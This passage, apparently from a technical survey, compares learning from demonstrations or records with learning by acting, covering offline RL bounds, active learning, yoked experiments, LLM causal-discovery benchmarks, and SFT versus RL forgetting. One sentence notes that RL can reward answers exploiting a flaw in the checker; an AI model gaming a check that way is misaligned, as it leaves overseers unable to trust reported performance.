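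With d = 20 and H = 10, that is 10 billion. In the example used in the proof, each step then has ten ordinary states and one special state that never appears in the record. The special state's features make its value √10 times that of an ordinary state. The ordinary states give a reward only at the last step, either +1 or −1, with an average of either 0 or 0.00001. The factors of √10 multiply over the ten steps, so a run that starts in the special state has a value of either 0 or 1. To find out which, the observer has to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.0005% of the time. Someone who could take one step from the special state would receive about 0.68 in one case and nothing in the other.

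Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for tasks without a fixed end, even the best possible record has to grow exponentially with the number of features. A helper who knows the family of possible problems, but not which one the learner faces, picks this record in advance. Each entry gives the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if the helper had repeated that action infinitely often. A record that left out the only state that mattered therefore can't explain the difficulty.

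In Zanette's example, a safe action gives a reward of ½. The other actions are points in a d-dimensional space, and they give no reward except possibly in one tiny region. The learner has to find out whether that region gives a reward. The closer an action is to the region's direction, the more likely it is to lead to a particular intermediate state, so an online learner can locate the region with d trials and test it with one more. For d = 21 and a discount factor of 0.99, that makes 22 trials, while a fixed record would need more than 200 billion entries to cover every place where the region might be. An offline learner can also locate the region from its record, but it can't test an action there.

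Both results concern deliberately constructed worst cases, and each of the 22 trials reveals exact probabilities that a real agent would have to estimate by repetition. According to Wang and colleagues, avoiding their worst case requires either data close to what the policy itself would produce or features that meet a much stronger condition, under which the features can express the result of each step of the calculation. The first requirement is more plausible for a record of somebody already doing the task well than for an arbitrary log.

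### Pessimism as a remedy

Offline errors cause harm when they make an option look too good, so a learner can lower its estimates for options it is unsure about. For example, a record might show that one slot machine paid an average of 0.6 over 10,000 plays, while a second paid 1 on both of its two plays. A learner that compares averages will choose the second. Subtracting a penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of plays, gives the first machine a score of 0.59 and the second about 0.29, so the learner chooses the first. An online learner would instead add 1/√n as a bonus, which gives the second machine about 1.71. It would try that machine and soon find out whether the two wins were luck.

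Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) show in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that with a valid penalty of this kind, the loss depends only on how well the record covers the best policy, so the record may be patchy elsewhere. A pessimistic learner will still miss the second machine if it is the better one, and Jin and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid such losses altogether. Their sharpest result assumes that both the transitions and the values are linear in known features, a condition that the example of Wang and colleagues doesn't meet.

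Fujimoto and colleagues use a more direct method, an algorithm that considers only actions similar to those in the recorded data. They prove that, in a simple setting with finitely many states and no randomness, it does at least as well as whoever produced the data. However, this restriction also keeps the learner from discovering anything very different from what is in the data.

### Choosing one's own questions

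The benefit of control over data is easiest to calculate when the learner asks yes-or-no questions instead of taking long runs of actions. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature above which a component fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing at random temperatures takes on the order of 1,000 tests. If the engineer instead tests the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on, ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* uses a threshold like this to show that choosing which points to label can reduce the number of labels from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

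The advantage of choosing tests disappears if the component fails only when it vibrates within a narrow band of frequencies, say a thousandth of the range wide. A test that finds no failure rules out only one of 1,000 places, so an even chance of finding the band takes about 500 tests, however cleverly the engineer chooses them. If the band covers a tenth of the range, about ten random tests will hit it, and two binary searches for its edges take another twenty or so. Dasgupta shows that the saving also depends on which boundary is correct when the boundaries are straight lines in two dimensions.

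*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) recounts a later result that active learning always needs fewer labels once the acceptable error is small enough. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the number of labels needed to find a given band doesn't depend on how precisely one then wants to locate its edges. At high enough precision, binary search for the edges saves labels overall. This helps little if one only needs to know whether a narrow band exists. Noise also reduces the savings, since one wrong answer sends a binary search into the wrong half. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), exponential savings typically appear only with fairly simple rules and favourable noise.

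The amount of data needed also depends on whether the learner picks from existing examples or makes up its own, as someone with a new espresso machine might choose which videos to watch or try the buttons. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, 2025) studies rules that divide a d-dimensional space with a flat boundary, which need not pass through the centre of the data. Learning from randomly chosen examples takes about d/ε labels, and picking examples from a pool barely improves on this unless the pool is exponentially large in d. A learner that can construct its own test points still has to find the smaller side of the boundary, but after that the number of queries it needs grows only as d times a power of log(1/ε).

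### A lock with twenty switches

Learning by action takes a great many attempts when almost every attempt gives the same result. Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each either up or down, and opens only when all 20 are right. It has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Someone who watches the owner open it once can learn the combination without trying any, while someone who tries combinations in random order will need about 524,000 attempts on average, or about six days at one per second.

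As with the narrow band, choosing the attempts carefully doesn't help, because each failure rules out only one combination. If the lock clicked whenever a switch moved into the right position, 20 attempts would be enough. So the number of attempts needed depends on the feedback at least as much as on the number of possibilities. In the K2 team's RL stage, the model also learned nothing from tasks at which every attempt failed.

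The demonstration saves effort only for the person watching, because someone first had to find or set the combination. Seeing one lock opened also does not reveal the combination of the next.

### Using demonstrations and interaction together

One compromise is to use demonstrations to guide the search while the learner finds out through its own actions what they leave out. *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (2025) trains a policy by RL on live interaction, with an extra loss term that keeps it close to recorded expert behaviour. This method needed fewer gradient steps than RL alone to reach comparable performance. Gradient steps measure computation, so fewer of them need not mean fewer risky trials in the real world.

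*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) considers a learner that has demonstrations and can act, but sees no rewards. Its lower bounds link demonstrations to estimating the reward, or what the expert is trying to achieve, and interaction to learning how the environment responds. This suggests that extra data from one source will not fully make up for a shortage of the other.

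A learner that can also query the expert may need only a smaller network. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, drop the assumption that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which often fails when a small model learns from a large one. Their algorithm, OVI, asks the expert for its action in situations that the learner reaches, as DAgger does. It looks for a policy that would match the expert's total reward rather than copying the whole policy, so the learner only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function. The value function can be much simpler than the policy, for instance when the expert chooses between equally good actions in a complicated way. Viano and colleagues prove that offline imitation cannot in general succeed under this weaker requirement. In control tasks with an expert network 64 units wide, OVI outperformed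 behaviour cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much narrower. However, the guarantee is loose, since halving the allowed shortfall in reward multiplies the bound on expert queries by 16.

How much the questions help also depends on what the demonstrations already cover. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) tested imitation on planning problems with an uncertain future and found that querying the expert lowered costs for every type of expert. The benefit was largest when the expert knew the future, because such an expert's demonstrations stay within a narrow set of situations, and smallest when the expert knew no more about the future than the learner and its demonstrations already covered most of what the learner would meet. The queries more than doubled the training time for one type of expert.

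## Experiments that separate acting from watching

In theory, a learner that only watches does worse because its data have gaps that a learner that acts would fill. Comparing the two directly doesn't test this well, because they normally end up with different data, and the better data alone could explain a better result. Psychologists avoid this problem with a yoked design, in which two learners get the same experience but only one controls it.

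### The kitten carousel

In the best-known yoked experiment, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other along with it, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with an apparent drop under one side. The kittens that had walked could tell the drop from the shallow side, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so.

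The passengers failed at visually guided behaviour, but this does not show that their sight was impaired. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* raises the possibility that both kittens had identical visual experiences, and that the passengers only lacked a link between what they saw and how to move. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the walking eye and failed it with the riding eye, so a general reluctance to move cannot explain the failure.

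But other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result. One team suspected that the passengers had paid less attention to their surroundings than the walkers had. The team worked with kittens that could not walk, giving some toy racing cars to watch and others a cart that they could set moving by lifting their heads. The attentive kittens learned to judge depth. Watching toy cars gives a kitten no control over where it goes, so some of the walkers' advantage in 1963 may have come from paying attention.

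### One player, two learners

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a software version of the carousel. They trained pairs of standard Q-learning agents, which usually take the action they rate highest, on 57 Atari games. Only the active agent in each pair played during training. Both agents learned from the same batches in the same order, drawn from the active agent's latest million steps. They had the same algorithm and type of network but different random starting weights. The passive agent played only when the researchers measured its performance, and it did not learn from those games.

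The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents rated different actions highest in more than 75% of game situations on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took, but less similar for other actions. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the error grew as training continued.

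As in offline RL generally, the passive agent cannot try the actions it overrates and find out that they are bad. Because it starts from different weights than its partner, it may overrate actions that the partner rarely takes.

Different starting weights cannot be the whole explanation, because Ostrovski and colleagues found the same problem in agents that started out identical. In their forked experiment, they trained one agent normally and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. Although the copy already played well and its data came from a policy identical to its own at the start, it got worse rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the researchers instead kept training the copy on a frozen store of past play, its performance still fell, but more slowly.

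The frozen agent mostly repeats its favourite action in each situation, so the new data contain very few examples of the alternatives. Training keeps changing the copy's weights, which also shifts its estimates for these rare actions. Once one of these estimates wrongly rises above the estimate for the favourite action, the copy chooses the rare action instead, and the frozen agent's games include too few examples of that action to correct the error.

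### Three suspected causes

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was bootstrapping, in which Q-learning updates estimates using other estimates, which lets errors spread. They had the passive agent update towards its partner's estimates instead of its own. This removed the excess overestimation, but the passive agent still failed to learn effectively except in the easiest games. They also removed bootstrapping entirely from the forked version by training the copy to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. Its predictions about the recorded play became accurate, but its own play collapsed. They concluded that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but does not cause it.

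Coverage mattered much more, and the passive agent did much better relative to its partner when the active agent took random actions more often. Making the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the new one made no substantial difference, because it did not lead the active agent to choose anything new. A larger store of past play mostly delayed the passive agent's failure. Training the passive agent more on the same data made it worse, so its failure was not simply due to too little training.

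The remaining possible explanation for the gap between the passive agent and its partner was the way a neural network generalises from common actions to rare ones. When the passive agent used its partner's first four layers and trained only the fifth and final layer, it played as well as its partner. It played worse as it trained more layers on its own. The tests of network size are harder to interpret because the main text says that wider networks narrowed the gap and deeper ones widened it, while the appendix says the opposite.

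In another test, the passive agent learned to reproduce its partner's estimates for every action, including those its partner didn't take. This greatly narrowed the gap, and in some games closed it. A passive agent can therefore learn much more when it also learns how its partner rated the rejected actions.

Ostrovski and colleagues also let both agents play, stored their experience separately, and trained the passive agent on a mixture of the two. The performance gap between the agents narrowed substantially when 10–20% of the mixture came from the passive agent's own play, and it disappeared at 50%. The passive agent's own games contain the actions it overrates, so even a small share of them can correct its errors.

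Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that training on almost any fixed set of data eventually makes this kind of agent unstable, unless something restrains it. They attribute earlier good results with offline RL on Atari to a larger dataset, 200 million steps instead of one million. Most of their follow-up tests used only four games, and their main agent had no safeguard against overrating unfamiliar actions. The experiments show how an ordinary Q-learner fails when it only watches, but a learner that imitates its partner or penalises uncertain estimates might do better.

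### People and a machine with four objects

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a yoked experiment with 306 adults, who had to find out which of four objects could switch on a machine. Any one of the right objects was enough under the easier rule, but the harder rule required all of them to be on the machine together. Earlier studies had found that adults do badly at the harder rule, but those participants had only watched.

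A third of the participants, the explorers, tested whatever combinations they liked and stopped when they wanted. Another third, the observers, each watched one explorer's tests and saw the results. The rest, whom Samiei and colleagues call passive proposers, suggested their own tests but got the results of an explorer's tests instead. In each group, 51 people faced the harder rule.

| Group (harder rule) | Identified the right objects | Identified the rule |
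|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Observers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

The explorers also did best under the easier rule, though all groups generally found it easier.

The proposers' result is weaker evidence than it looks that planning a test is useless without seeing its outcome. The 12% is only six people. Random guessing would pick the right set of objects out of 16 about 6% of the time and the right rule half the time, so the proposers learned very little, but their feedback may have been worse than none. Suppose a proposer chooses objects 1 and 2, while the matched explorer tests objects 3 and 4 and the machine stays off. A proposer who takes this as the result of the proposed test will draw the wrong conclusion about objects 1 and 2. The comparison between explorers and observers is more informative because both saw which test produced which result.

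Samiei and colleagues gave the same task to six language models, with 24 attempts at each rule. The models chose their own tests. An attempt succeeded if the model identified both the objects and the rule.

| | Successes under the harder rule | Successes under the easier rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
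| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Human explorers | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

Under the harder rule, GPT-5 succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the human explorers. Its successful attempts took 10.4 tests on average, while successful people used 11.2. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models generally remained below the top human performers, but they defined that group as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten it. The experiment also can't establish their claim that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, because no model took the observer's role.

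### Whose questions the data answer

The explorers may have done better than the observers simply because the tests addressed the explorers' own hypotheses. An explorer who suspects objects 1 and 2 will test those two, while an observer who suspects objects 3 and 4 has to watch that test and may never see one that would confirm or rule out their suspicion. The explorer also stops testing once their own doubts are resolved, even if the observer still has some.

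Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, recounts a related objection Russell Church raised in 1964. In the yoked experiments on learned helplessness, one dog could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, and its partner got the same shocks. Each shock ended when the dog in control pressed, so the timing fitted that dog's behaviour better than its partner's. This bias favours the dog in control in every pair, so testing more pairs doesn't remove it.

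The fit between the data and the person who chose them is a confound when an experiment tests whether acting helps beyond the data it produces. It matters less when the experiment tests only whether people learn more by acting, because getting answers to one's own questions is a large part of the benefit.

Schulz removed the differences between individuals by pairing two copies of the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. In one experiment, the copies played a game with two buttons. One copy usually got a reward after pressing B and then A, and rarely otherwise. Its twin got the same rewards in the same order, whatever it pressed. Both copies then learned a new task, and the copy whose rewards had depended on its presses learned faster in all eight pairs. But across the pairs, these copies had also pressed B then A in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, compared with 634 for their twins. When Schulz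 trained more copies on the same presses without the rewards, they gained nearly as much.

A further experiment removed this difference by giving both copies the same script of answers and the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed the same answer, while the other's were scattered at random. In all 16 pairs, the copy with consistent rewards again learned a new task faster. Its probability of answering correctly was higher by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

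Schulz describes the faster copy as having control, in the sense that its rewards depended on its answers. But it did not choose those answers, and it could have learned the same thing from a recording of someone else's actions and rewards. The experiment shows that consistent feedback is better preparation than random feedback, at least for small models and button games, but not that a learner has to act to benefit from consistent feedback.

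### Learning to experiment by watching

Another approach is to train an agent only by observation and then let it act. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests whether an agent can learn to run its own experiments by training on recorded ones.

The main task has five variables, A to E, connected by a causal graph that changes in every episode. For the first five steps, the agent can set a variable to 4 or −4 and see what happens to the others. It then has to make a given variable as large as possible. The training data came from an expert program that tried each variable in turn, worked out the graph and chose the best action. The agent learned by behaviour cloning and never acted during training.

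An agent could do well at this task by memorising which variables tend to affect which. To rule that out, Lampinen and colleagues removed from the training set every graph in which D affected E, directly or through other variables. This left 1,277 graph structures. In the test, the agent had to maximise E, and the strongest influences on E all ran through D. The agent therefore had to discover and use a kind of connection it had never seen in training.

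The agent got close to the best possible reward. Some simple rules can also earn a lot of reward on this task, such as repeating the action that produced the highest value of E or picking the variable most correlated with E. But the agent's choices matched the expert's strategy significantly more often than they matched any of the simple rules.

When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experimental phase from both training and testing, agents did much worse. Agents that instead watched the variables change naturally for the same number of steps did better than those with no such phase, but far worse than those that could intervene. Passive training had taught the agents how to experiment, but they still needed to run experiments to learn about a new graph.

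The variety of the training data also mattered. The agent did worse on new connections when trained on only 428 graph structures, and it did poorly when trained on 195. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant. The agent learned to test each relevant variable once and ignore the rest, even for combinations it had not seen in training.

A harder task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode the agent got a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature counted. It could find out by changing an object's features and then picking that object up. During training the agent also had to predict a written explanation of what had happened, for example that the relevant feature was shape and that this object was uniquely square. Agents trained without these explanations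 learned much less well.

Explanations could even compensate for ambiguous training data. In one test, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and explanations about the other features had the same effect.

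Lampinen and colleagues also tried a text version with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four example games in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two, then a game in which it was the third. The model could solve the new game if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers helped it considerably by trying ten sets of examples and keeping the one that worked best on the two familiar features. The model did worse if the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the answer, particularly when texture was the missing feature. The expert always tested texture last, so those examples never included a texture test.

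These results fit the theory, since the recordings contain the expert's interventions. The recordings also include the information the expert used, because the expert got it by experimenting. The agent therefore does not have to guess at hidden knowledge, as it would in the example with the prize behind one of two doors.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. Their graphs were small and had no feedback loops, the agents could choose from only a few experiments, and the agents' inputs and outputs fitted the task exactly. They expect that training by action will usually produce more robust strategies than passive learning. Hidden common causes also remain a problem, as they do for human scientists.

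### Do language models make use of their experiments?

Lampinen and colleagues limited the possible experiments and supplied examples of good ones. The *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* from Deb and colleagues is harder. A model gets a table of 15 to 50 observations of four to seven variables and has to submit a causal graph. In one condition it has only the table, while in the other it can also set variables, one at a time, and gets 10 to 25 new observations for each intervention. Interventions should help, because observation alone can identify a graph only up to Markov equivalence.

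The main score, directed F1, combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the model found. If half of the submitted arrows are correct and the model found a quarter of the true arrows, the score is 33%.

| Method | Without interventions | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC, a classical algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
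| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with statistical tools | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with statistical tools | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Random guessing | 23.6% | (uses no data) |

The classical algorithm's score tripled when it used a simple rule to choose interventions, so the interventions clearly contained useful information. Neither language model benefited from intervening when it worked from the raw data. With tools for calculating correlations and testing independence, both models scored higher when they could intervene than when they couldn't, but still lower than they did with raw data and interventions. Deb and colleagues found that models with tools spent more time on tests, intervened less and committed to fewer arrows.

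Without interventions, the classical algorithm scored below random guessing because it left most connections undirected when the data did not settle their direction. The score therefore favors guessing a direction over leaving it open, and it does not show that experimenting made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse. Deb and colleagues also counted the missing, extra, reversed and undirected connections in each graph. By this measure, Sonnet improved slightly, from 7.46 errors per graph without interventions to 7.25 with them.

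The sample was small too, with eight graphs at each of six difficulty levels. Deb and colleagues tested the difference for Sonnet at two of the levels, and it was not statistically significant at either. They call their results a "benchmark audit and calibration report" and note that they tried only two models with one prompt design each. The random score was high because the graphs had many arrows. It fell to 16.9% with sparser graphs, which would make it easier to tell skill from luck.

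*Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* reports a more favourable result for action.<br>

A 2026 paper compared two versions of a system built on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. One switched factors on and off itself, while the other watched them change at random at fixed intervals. The version that acted identified the causes faster. Random changes also reveal causes eventually, so the comparison mainly shows that choosing what to change saves time.

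### Newer models as investigators

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a problem closer to real work. A simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has started to perform badly. It has about 25 controls, and the model has 15 experiments in which to find the cause and recommend a fix. The controls have realistic names and units, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so general knowledge is an unreliable guide. A model passes if its fix achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its explanation of the cause is good enough.

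GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The results varied a lot between runs. In three attempts at the same 54 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 43%, 22% and 31%.

Because the simulation can evaluate every experiment, Chen and colleagues could see where each investigation went wrong. In their first runs, the two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction in almost 90% of cases, but tried a working fix in only about half. Their failed attempts usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, testing the right controls in the right direction in only 44% of cases. Once a model had tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or of those that needed different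 treatment for different subgroups.

When judged only by the fix, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 53% of cases. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them succeeded in 51%, while trying controls at random succeeded in 13%. The program combines watching with acting by using observation to choose which controls to test first and experiments to check those choices.

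Chen and colleagues did not test models that could only observe, so their results don't show how much the models gained from intervening. They varied the number of experiments for Claude Opus 5.5. With 30 experiments instead of 15, its pass rate rose by 13 percentage points. With eight, the share of cases it fixed fell by 13 points, though this drop could be chance. Memory also limited some models. Models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the whole history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%.

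Choosing experiments is of little use if the results do not affect what the model does next. Researchers often study this with bandit problems, in which a learner must divide its attempts between trying new options and repeating good ones, as if facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In a 2025 study cited by Chen and colleagues, Gupta, Hartford and Liu had language-model agents choose genes to alter and molecules to design. Shuffling the feedback, so that results no longer matched the experiments that had produced them, made little difference to the agents, which means they were learning little from the results. They also did worse than classical bandit methods.

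Training can improve a model's choice of experiments. Cooper and Velasquez trained a language model with only 1.5 billion parameters to choose interventions on systems whose causal graph it already knew, in order to learn the strength and form of each causal effect. At each step the model proposed four interventions, and the training favoured the one that most improved a separate learner. On a system with five variables, the median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard Bayesian method with the same number of interventions. The model learned to intervene almost entirely on the causes of variables with more than one cause, which is where experiments should be done according to causal theory. But the training procedure compared the four proposals by running all of them in the simulated system, which would be expensive in a real laboratory.

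## Demonstrations and own attempts in training language models

SFT and RL can bring a pretrained language model to equally high scores on a new task but preserve different amounts of its earlier ability.

### What each objective rewards

SFT adjusts the weights to minimise

−E[ log π(y | x) ], with answers y from a demonstrator,

where x is the question and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Policy-gradient RL minimises

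−E[ A(x, y) log π(y | x) ], with answers y from the model itself.

A is the advantage, an answer's reward relative to the rewards of the model's other answers, like the weights of +1.7 and −0.6 in the K2 team's training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out that the answers in the formulas come from different sources, and that only RL has negative examples, which lower the probability of bad answers.

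Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the demonstrator's answers. If the demonstration reads "the total is 12" and the model would have written "12 in total", SFT makes the model's own wording less likely, although it is correct. Reinforcement learning (RL) gives equal credit to both wordings and to any other answer that passes the check, even one that exploits a flaw in it. But RL can reinforce only answers the model produces, while a demonstration can teach an answer the model would never have found by trying.

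### Different routes to a perfect score

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer A to some question with probability 0.6, and the right answers B and C with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. One way to make it always right is to remove A and rescale the probabilities of B and C to add up to 1. Another is to train it on demonstrations of one right answer until it gives only that answer.

| Model | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) | Divergence from the original |
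|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A removed, the rest rescaled | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Trained only on B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Trained only on C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) ln( new(y) / old(y) ),

where the sum runs over the answers. It takes the answers that the new model gives and averages how much more likely they have become, on a logarithmic scale whose unit is the nat. Removing A makes B and C each 2.5 times as likely, and ln 2.5 is 0.92. Training on C makes C ten times as likely, and ln 10 is 2.30. All three trained models score 100%, but the one that learned from demonstrations of C has moved much further from where it started.

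Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing a model's wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the perfect model that diverges least from the original. They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the closest perfect policy that the model can represent. They call this preference for solutions close to the original model RL's Razor.

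The theorem idealises training somewhat. If training applies plain gradient steps directly to the scores that determine the three probabilities, B's probability rises relative to C's, because the model produces B more often and so training reinforces it more often. By the time A has fallen to 1%, B has reached about 95% and C about 4%. The divergence is then about 1.0, less than half of what demonstrations of C would cause.

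KL divergence also depends on direction. KL(old ‖ new) averages over the old model's answers instead. It is infinite for every perfect model in the table, because the old model often gave an answer that the new one never gives. Real models rarely give any answer a probability of zero. If each rejected answer kept a probability of 1%, KL(old ‖ new) would be about 2.1 for the rescaled model and 3.2 for the one trained on C. The order is the same in both directions, but the theorem is about KL(new ‖ old), whereas KL(old ‖ new) was the slightly better predictor in the experiments on forgetting.

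### Evidence that own attempts preserve more

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, Qwen 2.5, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can in simulation. Both methods used the same questions. The RL version used GRPO, which compares several attempts at each question, with a reward only for success and no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. They measured forgetting as a drop in performance on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. Because the trade-off between new and old performance depends on the training settings, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs.

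Performance on the old tests hardly changed as the models got better at the new task with RL, but it fell substantially with SFT. The drop was largest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp loss on the old tests.

To find out why, the researchers built a small task much like the example with A, B and C. A simple network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained only on the digits, where any even label counted as right for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. A curve based on KL(old ‖ new), measured on the digits alone, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58%. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

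The digit task also made it possible to calculate which set of perfectly accurate labels was closest to the original model. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. So the benefit came from which answers the model learned to give, and RL was only one way to find them.

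Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry task to test separately the effects of negative examples and of training on the model's own current answers. A version of RL that reinforced correct attempts and ignored wrong ones behaved much like GRPO. An offline method that contrasted other models' correct and incorrect answers behaved much like SFT. The difference between GRPO and SFT therefore came from using the model's own current answers.

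In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT, in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models learned to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and the tests for forgetting included whether they still refused harmful requests. Removing RL's usual penalty for diverging from the original model made little difference in most cases.

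This is surprising at first sight, because one would expect RL to forget more than SFT. An ideal policy would keep the old abilities and add the new one. SFT minimises KL(ideal ‖ model), which penalises the model for missing anything the ideal policy does. RL with a penalty for leaving the original model minimises KL(model ‖ ideal), which lets the model reproduce only part of what the ideal policy does and drop the rest.

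Chen and colleagues simulated forgetting with bell curves, one representing old knowledge and another the new task. When the model was a single curve that had to stretch or move, RL forgot more than SFT, as expected. By the time the model covered 90% of the new curve, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one under RL and 0.64 under SFT. When the model had two curves, RL moved the spare one to the new task and left the other nearly untouched, while SFT pulled weight away from the old curve and lost 0.12. Language models plausibly resemble the second case more than the first, but the simulation mainly shows that which method forgets more depends on the case one assumes.

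One of their results fits poorly with RL's Razor. In a variant called Self-SFT, the original model answered the questions and then trained only on the answers that a check found correct. These answers follow the distribution that Shenfeld and colleagues prove to be closest to the original. Yet for similar gains, Self-SFT forgot significantly more than RL. A likely reason is that a model which trains hard on a limited sample learns those particular answers instead of the distribution behind them. SFT forgot substantially less when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes less compute than generating them at every step.

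### The reply on behalf of SFT

In 2026, Shenfeld and other colleagues followed up RL's Razor with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which turns demonstrations into a kind of practice. It works like the on-policy distillation in DeepSeek-V4, in which a teacher supplies token probabilities for text that the student generated. In SDFT, the teacher is a second copy of the model that is given the demonstration, and its weights slowly follow the student's. The student therefore learns from its own text, as in RL, but needs no reward. Shenfeld and colleagues reported that models learned new tasks without catastrophic forgetting with SDFT but not with SFT.

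*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that these comparisons made SFT look worse than it is. Developers usually choose training settings by performance on the new task alone. These settings include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. A high learning rate can slightly improve performance on the new task while badly damaging the model's other abilities.

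Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment from the SDFT paper on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use than the SFT settings that scored highest on that task, but 9.27 points higher on tests of earlier abilities. Both figures compare SFT with SFT, so they don't measure the gap between SFT and RL. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a difference of one question on average.

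They also repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had seen SFT cause the most forgetting, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned general knowledge. With different settings, SFT matched RL on the new task, and the model lost essentially none of its earlier abilities. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' finding that a lower learning rate with Self-SFT reduced forgetting but could not reach the same performance.

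In a harder test, a model learned chemistry and then tool use. With the settings that reproduced the earlier result, the model trained with SFT scored 64.26% on tool use but forgot much of its chemistry. With gentler settings for the tool-use stage, it kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as the model trained with SDFT. SDFT worked with a wider range of settings, but its model also forgot a lot when the researchers chose the settings only by performance on the new task.

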